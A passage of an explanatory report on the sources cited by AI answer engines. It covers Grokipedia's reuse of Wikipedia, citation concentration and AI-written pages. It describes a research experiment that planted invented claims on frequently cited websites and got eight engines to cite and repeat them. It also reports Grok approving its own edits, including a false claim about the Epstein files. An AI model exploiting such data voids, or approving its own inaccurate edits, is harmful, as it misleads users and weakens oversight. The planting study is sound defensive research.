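Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected 883,858 articles within three days of Grokipedia's launch, almost the whole site, and found that 56% carried a notice that Grok had adapted the text from Wikipedia. They split the articles into short passages and compared their embeddings with those of the matching Wikipedia articles. The average similarity was 0.90 for articles with the notice and 0.77 for the rest. Some articles without the notice were also copies. For example, the Grokipedia and Wikipedia entries on an Indian power station share the error "Commissioned on 1996".

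Yet Wikipedia and its sister sites appeared only 445 times in Grokipedia's references, or about once in 100,000 citations. A reader who saw both encyclopedias cited in an answer might well take them for separate sources. Comparing their wording would easily reveal the connection, but a program that traced Grokipedia's links would almost never find it.

Where Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia, its sources are often worse. Wikipedia's editors rate the reliability of frequently discussed websites, and Triedman and Mantzarlis found that sites rated generally unreliable made up 5.4% of Grokipedia's citations and 2.9% of Wikipedia's. Scores that combine ratings from experts outside Wikipedia gave a similar result. Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site Infowars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither.

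Studies conflict on whether Grokipedia cites academic sources more than Wikipedia does. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains and only two among Wikipedia's. A later version of *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) reports a lower academic share for Grokipedia than for Wikipedia, both in heavily edited articles and in 200 articles on core topics collected in September 2026. Both results could be right, because the samples differ and a list of top domains misses journals spread over many smaller sites. Both studies found that Grokipedia relies less on news outlets than Wikipedia does.

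In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) reported 32 errors in his own Grokipedia entry, which was labelled "fact-checked by Grok". He judged that Grok had invented only seven of them outright. A second Grokipedia article merged Adair, a journalism professor, with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. Such an article could attribute facts to the wrong man even if every fact had a genuine source.

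Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns, found a false claim in Grokipedia that her former research team had censored 22 million tweets. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, she traces the claim to a critic of the team, whose allegation another writer included in written testimony to Congress. She reported the error, and Grokipedia corrected it about two weeks later. The testimony was a real document that contained the claim, so checking that the source existed would not have caught the error.

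Grok has also become the main reviewer of its own work. Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that by early 2026 Grok was making more than three-quarters of the suggested edits and accepting about two-thirds of its own. On 31 January it suggested adding that Musk had never been mentioned in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, although the batch released a day earlier mentioned him several times.

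The date test is hard to use on Grokipedia because its edit history is unreliable. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) reports that many edits once listed as accepted now appear as rejected, apparently because of a mass rewrite on 14 March. In several cases, the article still contained the edited text. The researchers had to compare copies in the Wayback Machine, an independent web archive, to find out whether articles had changed. None of about 480 articles had changed after 24 April, and 13,002 suggestions were waiting for a decision. Updates resumed in late September, according to Adair.

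### How often answer engines cite Grokipedia

Two estimates from January 2026 of how often ChatGPT cites Grokipedia seem to contradict each other. Ahrefs, a company that sells search data, found Grokipedia cited in more than 263,000 ChatGPT answers to 13.6 million prompts, or 1.9%. Profound, a marketing platform, estimated that Grokipedia received 0.01 to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations. Both figures appear in an article for The Verge by Hart (2026), *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*.

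Part of the difference is in what the companies count. Ahrefs counts answers with at least one link to Grokipedia, while Profound counts individual links. Suppose that each of those answers links to Grokipedia once and that ChatGPT cites 14.7 pages per answer, the average in an audit described below. Grokipedia's share of all links would then be

1.93% / 14.7 ≈ 0.13%

This is still at least six times Profound's estimate. If ChatGPT cited only three pages per answer, as Chen and Koudas found for questions about home internet, the share would be 0.64% and the remaining gap would be wider.

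The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions the two companies use. Ahrefs draws on a large set of search-engine queries, which presumably includes many lookups of people, places and terms. Profound serves marketers, so its data may contain more questions about products, which an encyclopedia is less useful for answering. Neither company has a random sample of what ChatGPT's users ask, so the 1.9% is not the share of users who see Grokipedia.

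Ahrefs' counts for the other engines were far lower:

| Engine | Prompts | Answers citing Grokipedia | Citation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13.6 million | 263,000 | 1.9% |
| Gemini | 9.5 million | 8,600 | 0.09% |
| Copilot | 14 million | 7,700 | 0.06% |
| Google AI Overviews | 120 million | 567 | 0.0005% |
| Perplexity | 14 million | 2 | 0.00001% |

English Wikipedia appeared in 2.9 million of the ChatGPT answers, or 21%. Law's broader Ahrefs comparison, *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, found 24.9 million AI citations for Wikipedia and 356,200 for Grokipedia, a ratio of 70 to 1. For visits from search engines, the ratio was 1,615 to 1. Grokipedia therefore competed much more strongly with Wikipedia in AI answers than in ordinary search.

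Grokipedia appeared mostly in answers to obscure questions, as one would expect in a data void, where an encyclopedia with a page on almost everything has few competitors. GPT-5.2, a model behind ChatGPT, cited Grokipedia nine times when The Guardian asked it more than a dozen questions, Dataconomy reports. None of those citations was on topics where the press had widely reported Grokipedia's errors, such as the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. But ChatGPT did cite it for claims about the historian Richard Evans that The Guardian had already debunked. An analyst told Hart that AI Overviews usually showed Grokipedia among several other sources, whereas ChatGPT often listed it among the first.

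### The fall in citations after January 2026

Grokipedia's visibility in Google began to drop in late January and early February 2026. Peec AI found that ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews all cut their citations of Grokipedia at the same time. An update on 3 August to Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026) reported further losses.

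The size of the fall is less certain. *The Rise and Fall of Grokipedia*, a blog post from the marketing agency Stan Ventures, reports that mentions of Grokipedia in AI Overviews fell from 1,000 a day on 10 January to 132 a day on 1 April, and that mentions in ChatGPT fell from about 26 a day in December to none by 28 February. But 26 a day is far too few to produce the 263,000 answers that Ahrefs had counted by January, so the post's figures must come from a different set of prompts or a different method. They are useful mainly for showing the direction of the change. It is unclear how often engines have cited Grokipedia since it resumed updating.

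Peec AI's explanation is that ChatGPT depends heavily on Google Search, so a site that loses its ranking there disappears from ChatGPT too. If so, one ranking decision protected users of several products from a weak source, but a bad decision could expose them all to one. The timing fits, but The Guardian and The Verge had also just reported on the citations, and OpenAI could have reacted on its own. Chen and Koudas also found little overlap between ChatGPT's pages and Google's top results, which makes such a close dependence harder to believe.

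### An AI-written page is not necessarily a false one

Grokipedia is openly labeled as AI-written. Most AI-written pages have no such label, so researchers have to estimate how many there are. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions from real users to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their public websites. The questions covered health (257), politics (175) and the environment (280). The engines cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers extracted text from 19,154 of them.

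They ran this text through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a passage, and it classed 3,056 pages, or 16%, as likely or highly likely to be AI-written. Copilot had the highest share at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%. These shares are percentages of all the pages each engine cited, including pages with no readable text, so they are probably somewhat low.

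Pangram's accuracy depended on the test. It made no mistakes on 200 human texts from before 2022 or on 200 texts that the researchers had generated themselves. They then took 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material, and Pangram missed 31.4% of them. If it misses AI-written pages at the same rate everywhere and never flags a human one, the true share of AI-written pages is about

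16% / (1 − 0.314) ≈ 23%

That correction is rough. Some of the 105 articles may have had human authors, in which case Pangram missed fewer than it seems. Zero false alarms in 200 texts is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, and the test may not have covered the style in which health charities and government agencies write. The researchers treat 16% as a lower bound, which seems reasonable for the pages they could read.

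Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the pages were accurate, and they note that AI-written content isn't always of low quality. Several flagged pages were on PubMed Central, the US government's archive of biomedical papers. A scientist who uses a chatbot to polish a paper's English may trigger the detector without changing the results. People also introduce falsehoods, as they did with the invented minister's name and the aardvark nickname.

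A page that a model wrote by summarizing other pages is not an independent source, because it adds no evidence to theirs. The engines cited 28 flagged pages from factually.co, a site that calls itself an "AI-powered research tool".

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, found that this kind of dependence can grow without making answers noticeably less accurate. When 67% of the pages in their test collection were AI-written, so was more than 80% of what the search step returned, yet answer accuracy stayed stable. A company that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed that most of its evidence was AI-written.

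### From AI answer to web page and back

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, simulated the whole loop. In one example, they gave GPT-5.2 six web pages and asked it ten times to name the best streamers on the video site Twitch, and the answers varied. They then had a model expand one answer into an online article, replaced one of the original pages with it, and asked the question ten more times. After five rounds, every streamer appeared either in all ten answers or in none. One who had started in half of the answers was now in all of them, and another popular streamer no longer appeared in any.

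Across 1,019 questions and three families of models, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations ended with the model giving essentially the same answer every time. Control runs without the model's own articles did not converge this way. The models also cited their own articles more often than the original pages, even after the researchers controlled for quality. Nine repeats of the Twitch question each ended with different names, so the consensus seems to have depended largely on chance.

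The simulations measure variety rather than accuracy, since Druck and Smith left out questions with a single correct answer. Two of their three designs also put the model's articles straight into its context, which assumes an engine would always retrieve them. In the third, the articles competed with the original pages in a search. None included new articles by people, which could slow or prevent a collapse on the real web. Druck and Smith work for a marketing firm whose clients care about being named in AI answers, but this has no obvious bearing on the result.

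Outside the laboratory, researchers have documented parts of the loop. ChatGPT cites encyclopedia articles written by Grok, and other engines cite AI-generated research published by factually.co. But none of these studies followed a single claim from an answer engine's reply to a web page and back into an answer. That has very likely happened, but this is an inference from the large number of AI-written pages among the citations.

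Catching such a loop would be harder than on Wikipedia. Wikipedia's edit history showed that Wilhelm first appeared on 8 February 2009, so any source could be compared with that date. ChatGPT's answers are mostly private and have no public history, so if a web page and an answer make the same false claim, an outsider usually can't tell which came first. Researchers can get around this by inventing a claim themselves, because then they know when and where it first appeared.

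## How concentrated the sources of AI answers are

If an engine takes a fifth of its citations from one website, that site's weaknesses, such as lax moderation or a political slant, can affect answers on almost any subject, whereas a single false page misleads only people who ask about its subject. Several research teams have counted citations to find out how common such dependence is, and their results partly conflict.

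### Four measures

The top-k share is the simplest measure of concentration. An engine's top-20 share, for example, is the percentage of its citations that go to its 20 most-cited sites. It doesn't show how citations are distributed among those 20 sites or among the rest.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) covers all sites. It is the sum of their squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is 1 if one site gets every citation and close to 0 if a great many sites get a few each. Competition regulators multiply it by 10,000. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equally cited sources that would produce the same index.

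Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, report an HHI of 0.094 for the sites cited by the mobile app of Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot. The citations were as concentrated as if about 10.6 sites had received equal shares (1 / 0.094). But one domain received 28.6% of them, and the square of that share, 0.082, makes up 87% of the index. The figure of 10.6 also doesn't account for copying between sites, which the effective number of sources in the first section was meant to capture.

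The Gini index measures inequality among the sites that an engine cited at least once. If xᵢ is the number of citations to site i, n the number of sites and x̄ the average per site, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all sites have the same number of citations and approaches 1 if one site has nearly all of them. Gini and HHI can move in opposite directions. Suppose an engine cites ten sites ten times each, so that the HHI is 0.10 and the Gini is 0. If it then cites another 90 sites once each, the HHI falls to 0.03, equivalent to about 33 equally cited sites, while the Gini rises to 0.43. The engine now depends less on the original ten, so the HHI is the better guide to the risk of relying on a few sites, although most audits report the Gini.

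The Jaccard overlap of two lists is the number of sites on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two top-20 lists with ten sites in common have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33.

### Ten engines and 120 questions

Liu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai compared more engines than anyone else. In March 2026 they put 120 questions, about half in Chinese and half in English, to ten engines and collected 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains. The top 20 domains' share of citations ranged from 20.5% on DeepSeek to 70.8% on Baidu's Wenxin.

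The number of citations could explain part of this range, since 20 sites can easily supply a large share of a short list, but it doesn't explain the difference between Wenxin and ChatGPT. Wenxin's 1,451 citations came from 265 domains, while ChatGPT's 1,512 came from 854. Wenxin took 20.0% of its citations from Baijiahao, Baidu's own publishing platform, whereas ChatGPT's most-cited domain, Wikipedia, supplied only 3.2%.

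The engines mostly favored different sites. On average, two engines' top-20 lists shared about seven sites (an overlap score of 0.201). Google's AI search and Grok were much closer, sharing eight of their top ten sites, and Reddit came first on both. All ten engines cited the Chinese shopping site SMZDM at least once, so a false page there could in principle reach users of any of them. Ordinary users could publish on an average of 12.7 of an engine's top 20 domains, and the team later planted invented topics on some of these sites.

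Concentration also varied with the topic. The median top-20 share was 46.8% for product questions, 45.2% for opinion, 41.5% for technical documentation and 30.7% for news. Each topic had only about 30 questions, which pushes all four figures up, but the topics can still be usefully compared.

*Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) helps to show whether Wenxin's result reflects Baidu's choices or the Chinese-language web, because it also covers Google's AI overviews in Chinese and English. The most-cited site received 27.1% of Baidu's citations, compared with 6.6% of Google's in Chinese and 5.5% in English. Language made little difference to Google's figure, so most of the gap seems to come from Baidu, though Google may also draw on Chinese-language sites outside mainland China.

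Zhen and colleagues' study is larger, with 614 questions, four Chinese engines and 160,860 citations, but they work for a company that monitors AI search for brands, so their figures are weak evidence on their own. They found an HHI of about 0.01 for DeepSeek, equivalent to 100 equally cited sources. The Fudan census also found that DeepSeek cites far more varied sites than Doubao, which makes the ranking more credible than either company-collected figure. Across all the engines in Zhen and colleagues' data, the top domain received less than 30% of the citations for 95.3% of questions. A site can therefore dominate an engine's citations overall without dominating many individual questions, if the engine cites it on many different subjects. The questions where one domain reached 30% were mostly ones with an official answer, such as how to apply for public housing in Zhengzhou, where relying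 on one source is sensible.

### Heavy heads and long tails

Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit of health, politics and environment questions shows that an engine can cite thousands of sites and still depend heavily on a few.

| Engine | Citations per answer | Sites cited | Share of top 25 sites | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 14.7 | 3,964 | 29.9% | 0.65 |
| Gemini | 7.3 | 2,369 | 27.9% | 0.60 |
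| Perplexity | 7.9 | 1,750 | 31.6% | 0.56 |
| Copilot | 8.4 | 3,286 | 15.6% | 0.49 |

Across the four engines, 59.1% of the sites appeared only once, yet the top 25 received 23.8% of all citations. Perplexity had the highest top-25 share but a lower Gini than ChatGPT or Gemini. ChatGPT's many rarely cited sites probably explain much of this difference in Gini, just as the 90 extra sites raised the Gini in the example above.

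Government websites received 33.0% of citations to the top 25 sites, Wikipedia 15.2%, and social media such as Reddit and YouTube 8.8%. An outsider can't easily plant a page on a government site, so this concentration is less dangerous than Wenxin's reliance on Baijiahao, where new accounts can publish. However, the engines may still repeat a government's own errors.

Engines rank differently on different sets of questions. ChatGPT has the highest Gini coefficient in the table, but *Don't Measure Once* (2026), which tracked four product and service categories from January to March 2026, found it second-lowest of four engines, at 0.684. Google's AI Mode was highest, at 0.782. Averages varied almost as much by category as by engine, ranging from 0.680 for sporting goods to 0.750 for telecommunications.

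The count also depends on how a site is defined. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (Żatuchin, 2026) found that 80% of 131,514 citations came from 3,863 sites if all subdomains of an address such as bbc.co.uk counted as one site, and from 4,906 if each subdomain counted separately. Neither method measures the number of independent sources very well, since two Reddit threads at the same address may come from people who have never met.

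### News

Concentration looks most severe in news. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analyzed about 24,000 conversations from March to May 2025 in which users compared search models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Of the 366,087 citations, 9% led to news outlets. The top 20 outlets received 67.3% of OpenAI's news citations, 31.9% of Google's and 28.5% of Perplexity's.

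The three companies have fairly similar Gini coefficients, at 0.83 for OpenAI, 0.77 for Perplexity and 0.69 for Google. Yang's list of outlets allows a rough calculation of the HHI, which shows a much larger difference. OpenAI's models took 22.8% of their news citations from Reuters and 12.2% from AP, and their HHI is about 0.08, equivalent to 12 equally cited sources. For Google and Perplexity, the equivalent is at least 80. High-quality sources received 96.2% of OpenAI's rated news citations. But Reuters and AP have both published serious errors, as the tariff and missile stories showed, and an engine that relies on them so heavily has fewer chances to detect such errors.

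*AI's got news for you* (Powell and Jung, 2026), a report for the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), examined four engines in the UK. IPPR's *Revealed* describes the test as small-scale, with 100 randomly generated news questions and more than 2,500 links. On average, 34% of an engine's news citations went to a single brand, according to Press Gazette. The BBC received 41% of the news links in Google's AI Overviews and 31% on Perplexity. A 41% share alone adds 0.168 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), so AI Overviews had the equivalent of at most six equal news sources.

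*ChatGPT's top news sources revealed* reports, from the same research, that the Guardian appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers. This is a share of answers rather than links, so it isn't comparable with the 34%.

In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access*, the media researcher Rasmus Kleis Nielsen compares the IPPR results with 2017 data on how people in the UK found news. He finds a far higher HHI for the four AI tools than for online news that people reached directly or through search, social media and aggregators. Nielsen warns that the data are not directly comparable, since most of the 2017 figures come from tracking real users, while the AI figures come from researchers' prompts. The nine-year gap between the two sets of data also limits the comparison. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, estimates that the BBC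 now receives 40% of visits to UK news sites with a known owner, so a 41% share in AI Overviews is not unusual by that standard.

Carragher made the same kind of comparison for up to 76 countries, using current traffic. In the median country, citations were more concentrated than visits to the same news outlets by a factor of 1.23 for Grok, 1.35 for ChatGPT, 1.57 for AI Overviews, 1.60 for Copilot and 2.08 for Gemini. The citation counts come from Ahrefs, whose questions are proprietary and lean towards English and the United States. A smaller public dataset showed a difference in the same direction but covered few countries. Engines list only a few sources per answer, so some extra concentration may be unavoidable.

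Different engines also agreed more than the popularity of news sites can explain. If two engines resembled each other only because both tended to cite much-visited outlets, the correlation between their rankings would be about 0.26, but the median correlation was 0.65. Asking a second engine is therefore a weaker check on a news story than it appears. Some of the agreement may come from the questions, because outlets that cover the subjects Ahrefs asks about would rank high on every engine.

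### Evidence that AI search uses more varied sources

Other researchers have found that AI engines' sources are less concentrated than those of traditional search engines. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, put 55,936 queries to six AI engines and to ordinary Google and Bing. The AI engines had Gini indices between 0.76 and 0.86, compared with 0.87 for Google and 0.89 for Bing, where a higher index means more concentration. Of the domains in the study, 37% appeared only in AI results.

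There are reasons to discount the difference in Gini. It was statistically clear against both search engines only for Gemini and Grok, which also supplied the fewest citations. Grok gave 62,420 citations and had a Gini of 0.76, while Copilot gave over a million and had a Gini of 0.86. In a small sample, most sites have a single citation, which makes the distribution look equal, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that low counts play a part. Self-promotion may also have raised Bing's Gini, since 28% of its results from sites with a media rating led to bing.com.

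The 37% figure is harder to dismiss, and a second study supports it. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries through Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini in December 2025. The web's 1,000 most popular sites supplied 52.7% of first-ranked sources in Google Search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. Across all sources, the shares were closer, at 37.8%, 36.5% and 27.9%. All three systems returned about nine sources per query, so the number of sources can't explain these differences.

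An engine can cite unpopular sites and still be completely concentrated, as it would be if it used one obscure blog for every answer. But Gemini also cited the largest number of different sites outside the top 10,000. A drawback of this variety is that, for questions about US politicians, Gemini cited congress.gov less often than Google Search did, and Fandom and Grokipedia more often.

In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) tracked US households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. Visits from ChatGPT were less concentrated across sites than visits from Google, with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 0.0055 against 0.0191. These values are equivalent to visits split equally among about 180 sites for ChatGPT and 52 for Google.

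Within a single household, however, ChatGPT visits were more concentrated than Google visits, with an average HHI of 0.130 compared with 0.077 in weeks when the household followed at least ten links from each service. Shi and colleagues suggest that different households used ChatGPT to reach different specialist sites, so their combined visits looked varied even though each household's own visits did not. These figures cover only the sites people opened, and 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a recorded visit.

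Much of the disagreement between studies arises because some measure concentration across all answers and others within each answer, and because they compare AI citations with different things. Carragher and Nielsen compared AI citations of news with audiences, while Zhang and colleagues compared citations of every kind with search results. An engine may draw on more sites overall and still show each user fewer. In Zhang and colleagues' data, an average AI answer cited 3.4 domains, compared with 7.3 on a page of search results. Both levels affect how errors spread. Variety across answers limits how many of them one bad site can affect, but a user whose answer relies on three sites has little chance of noticing that one of them is wrong.

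### Shared indexes

Like ChatGPT, Perplexity reads more pages than it cites. *The attribution crisis in LLM search results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that Perplexity's Sonar model visited about ten relevant pages per query and cited three or four. Citation counts omit the uncited pages and don't show whether two engines share a search index.

This is what is publicly known or reported about six groups of products:

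| Engine | Index | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews and AI Mode | Google's | Google's documentation |
| Gemini | Google's | Zhang and colleagues; Google offers search grounding for the model |
| Copilot Search | Bing's | It is part of Bing |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI's own, Bing and other providers | OpenAI confirms Bing for some business and university accounts; the rest comes from Peec AI |
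| Claude | Brave's | Anthropic's list of subprocessors, and Willison's comparison of results |
| Grok | No outside provider reported | Zhang and colleagues |

Similar citations are not reliable evidence that two engines share an index. Gemini and AI Overviews both use Google's index, yet their sources for the same query overlapped by only 0.11 on average. Google's AI search and Grok shared eight of their top ten domains in the Fudan census, even though Grok's developer reports no outside provider. Popular sites will appear on many such lists whichever index an engine uses.

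Harmful sites may be an exception to the low overlap. Zhang and colleagues checked cited domains against security companies' warnings and found 439 that at least two companies had flagged. When they compared the flagged domains that different engines returned for the same query, 85% of engine pairs had an average overlap above 0.5. These lists usually contained a single domain, so the overlap for a given query was often either complete or zero. The warnings also concern threats such as malware, not false claims. Still, the result suggests that several engines can return the same harmful site for the same query.

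### Engines that cite their owners' sites

Grouping websites by owner makes sources look more concentrated. If five outlets each receive 20% of citations, the HHI is 0.20. If two of them belong to one company, grouping by owner raises the HHI to 0.4² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.28, and the equivalent number of sources falls from 5 to 3.6. In Carragher's data on visits to news sites, grouping by owner raised the HHI by a median factor of 1.30.

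Sometimes the owner also runs the engine. The Fudan team compared how often three Chinese engines cited their parent companies' sites with how often other engines cited the same sites:

| Engine | Parent company | Share of citations to parent's sites | Multiple of other engines' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin | Baidu | 24.4% | 13.7 |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 25.9% | 13.5 |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | 14.2% | 6.3 |

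The ratios don't prove that the companies favor their own sites deliberately. Baidu can index Baijiahao completely, while its rivals may have trouble crawling it, and no other engine in the census cited it. Either way, one company decides what people may post on the site, what enters the index and what the answer cites, so nobody outside the company checks for moderation mistakes before they reach an answer.

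Google shows a milder version of this. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited google.com and YouTube more often than Google Search listed them. Gemini also favored YouTube, though by a smaller margin.

### Licensing deals and blocked crawlers

Some publishers sell AI companies the right to use their articles, and others block them. Either choice can narrow the range of sources. Nielsen points out that some of the brands that dominate AI answers have commercial deals with the AI companies. OpenAI, for instance, has agreements with AP, the Financial Times and Axios, which were the second, third and fourth most-cited news outlets in Yang's data for OpenAI's models. The deals may lead to citations, but these are also large, reliable outlets that an engine might well cite anyway, and AI companies have an obvious reason to sign deals with the publishers they find most useful. None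 of these audits compared citations before and after a deal, which could help show whether deals lead to citations.

The evidence on blocking is stronger. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers that appeared for at least 20 queries in both Google Search and AI Overviews but never in Gemini. They include the BBC, Reuters, CNN, Nature and The New York Times. All 21 block Google-Extended, which opts their content out of being used to train Gemini or support its answers. This opt-out does not apply to AI Overviews, which probably explains why the BBC led in AI Overviews but was missing from Gemini in the IPPR audit. Yet AI Overviews also cited blocking sites less often than Google Search did, and nobody has explained why.

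IPPR wants regulators to make Google pay publishers fairly for using their work. Payment might persuade more publishers to give AI engines access, which would give the engines more sources to choose from. But if only the largest publishers get deals, licensing could concentrate citations further.

### Copies that count as separate sources

None of the audits traced citations back to the original report, so a citation of an AP story on Yahoo counts towards Yahoo. Yahoo republishes stories from many other outlets, and it was among the ten most-cited news sites for both Google and Perplexity in Yang's data.

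Republished stories could hide much of the concentration. OpenAI's news citations had an HHI equivalent to about 12 equally cited sources, and Reuters accounted for 22.8% of them. If one in five citations to outlets other than Reuters and AP led to a republished Reuters story, Reuters would be the origin of 35.8% of the citations, and the equivalent number of sources would fall to between six and seven. The one-in-five figure is hypothetical, because measuring the true share would require comparing the text of the cited pages.

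## An experiment that planted invented topics on frequently cited websites

In spring 2026, Liu and colleagues, the Fudan University team behind the ten-engine census, published invented claims on frequently cited websites. They wanted to test how easily a stranger could get a falsehood into an AI answer this way. Citation audits can't show this because they count links to pages that already exist. The team chose harmless subjects and avoided health, finance, politics and public safety.

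### Three topics with unique markers

The main experiment used three topics. The first was an invented engineering concept, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", which supposedly cut bubble formation in spacecraft fuel tanks by 94.7%. The second was whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, a real question that many people had already written about. The third was an invented keyboard that supposedly reduced wrist pressure by 62.3%.

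Every article contained names and numbers that the team had invented as markers. One article on programmers credited "Nexus Workforce Analytics" with the finding that AI already completes 91.3% of junior developers' tasks. If that figure appears in an answer, it almost certainly came from the team's pages, not the model's training.

Before publishing anything, the team asked all ten engines questions about each topic and searched the web for the markers. Two researchers separately judged whether each answer contained a specific factual claim about the topic. The share of engines giving such an answer had to be below 0.05, so with ten engines, a single one was enough to disqualify a topic. For the question about programmers, which every engine could answer, the team applied the test to the markers instead.

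From the sites where it could publish, the team picked the one that each engine had cited most in the census. Some choices overlapped, leaving nine sites. The team published one article per topic on each site, 27 in all, and then questioned the engines daily for a week.

The team recorded links to its pages separately from markers in the answer text, so an answer could count towards the adoption rate without citing anything. An answer could also repeat a marker while doubting the claim.

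The results suggest that an answer denying the existence of the "Cactus Gravity Protocol" did not count as adoption, even though the name itself was one of the markers. None of Perplexity's 35 answers on this topic counted as adoption, which would be very unlikely if repeating the name from the question were enough.

### One set of answers, two sets of rates

Eight of the ten engines cited the invented concept within seven days. Doubao cited it on the first day, ChatGPT and Wenxin took three to five days, and DeepSeek and Qwen never cited it. The table includes each engine's answers starting from the day it first cited the concept.

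| Engine | Answers | Cited a planted page | Repeated a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 35 | 30 | 23 |
| Grok | 32 | 30 | 17 |
| Wenxin | 25 | 16 | 12 |
| Kimi | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| Google AI | 33 | 15 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 7 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 35 | 13 | 0 |
| Yuanbao | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Google's AI search cited the pages in nearly half of its answers but hardly ever repeated their claims, whereas Doubao usually did both. Comparing only their citations would make the two engines seem more alike than they were.

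The paper reports the overall results in two ways:

| Answers counted | Number | Citation rate | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All topics, all engines, whole week | 1,004 | 17.5% (176) | 7.5% (75) |
| Invented concept, after first citation | 205 | 62.9% (129) | 32.2% (66) |
| Invented keyboard, after first citation | 85 | 36.5% (31) | 4.7% (4) |
| Junior programmers, after first citation | 85 | 18.8% (16) | 3.5% (3) |

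The 176 citing answers in the first row are the same ones counted in the other three rows (129 + 31 + 16), but the denominator falls from 1,004 answers to 375. The smaller denominator excludes engines that never cited a topic and, for the other engines, the days before they first cited it. Each count also starts on a day when the engine is known to have cited the page, which raises the rate.

The 62.9% therefore measures how often an engine kept citing the invented concept once it had started, not the chance that a planted page reaches a user. It is not directly comparable to the 17.5%, which measures something else. Mehri and colleagues warn that two citation figures can differ simply because they are averages over different things.

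The rates after first citation also understate the differences between the topics. If the 1,004 answers were split about evenly among the three topics, the citation rates for the whole week were roughly 39% for the concept, 9% for the keyboard and 5% for the programmers. On that assumption, the concept's rate was about eight times that of the much-discussed question about programmers, rather than three times as in the table.

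### Ten more topics

The team repeated the test with ten other invented topics, including a smart door latch, a toy, a soymilk stall and a bookstore. It published one post about each on three sites that had worked well the first time and collected 2,100 answers over a week. Of these, 680 (32.4%) cited a post and 604 (28.8%) contained a marker. These rates cover the whole week, so they are comparable to the 39% figure, not the 62.9%.

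At least one engine cited posts on nine of the ten topics, at rates ranging from 22.4% for the door latch to 58.1% for a photography project. No engine cited posts on the tenth topic, an aroma storage box, apparently because the engines misread its name or changed it to something else. DeepSeek again cited none of the posts.

Adoption was nearly as common as citation here, but for the Cactus Gravity Protocol it was only about half as common as citation. The difference may be because the new markers included plain facts, such as a shop's prices and opening hours, which an answer about the shop would naturally repeat.

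The paper gives each of these rates a margin of error of about two percentage points. This is too narrow because the calculation treats the 2,100 answers as independent, although they come from repeating 30 questions to the same ten engines. The interval for the share of topics that succeed, from 60% to 98%, better reflects the uncertainty.

### Which website carried the post

To test how much the website mattered, the team wrote pairs of articles about five little-known travel destinations, matching each pair in structure, length and timing. One article went on a site that the engines cited often, and the other on a site they had cited rarely or never. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site produced the first citation or marker.

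The team then added posts on the less-cited sites until an engine cited them. In the best case this took 20 posts, on a site that the engines had cited three times in the census. In the worst case, 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress blog went uncited for a week.

The articles in each pair differed in content as well as website. One gave a favorable account of the destination, and the other was full of warnings. According to the paper, the team balanced these accounts across sites, but in its list of markers the favorable one is on the often-cited site all five times. Engines may be more likely to use a favorable account when somebody is planning a trip. That could affect which article appeared first, but it seems unlikely to explain why one post succeeded and 40 failed.

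A better alternative explanation for the blog's failure is that its pages were missing from the engines' indexes. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* that this can matter a great deal. They made up 56 stories, published one page about each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Pages on an established website appeared in 101 of 180 answers. Pages on new websites, which all used the same hosting service, appeared in 55 of 189 answers if the researchers had submitted them to Google, and in none of 135 if they had not.

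Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for indexing time. The engines may have indexed the blog but not used it, or never indexed it at all. An often-cited site has an advantage in either case, because crawlers visit it constantly.

### Who controls what gets published

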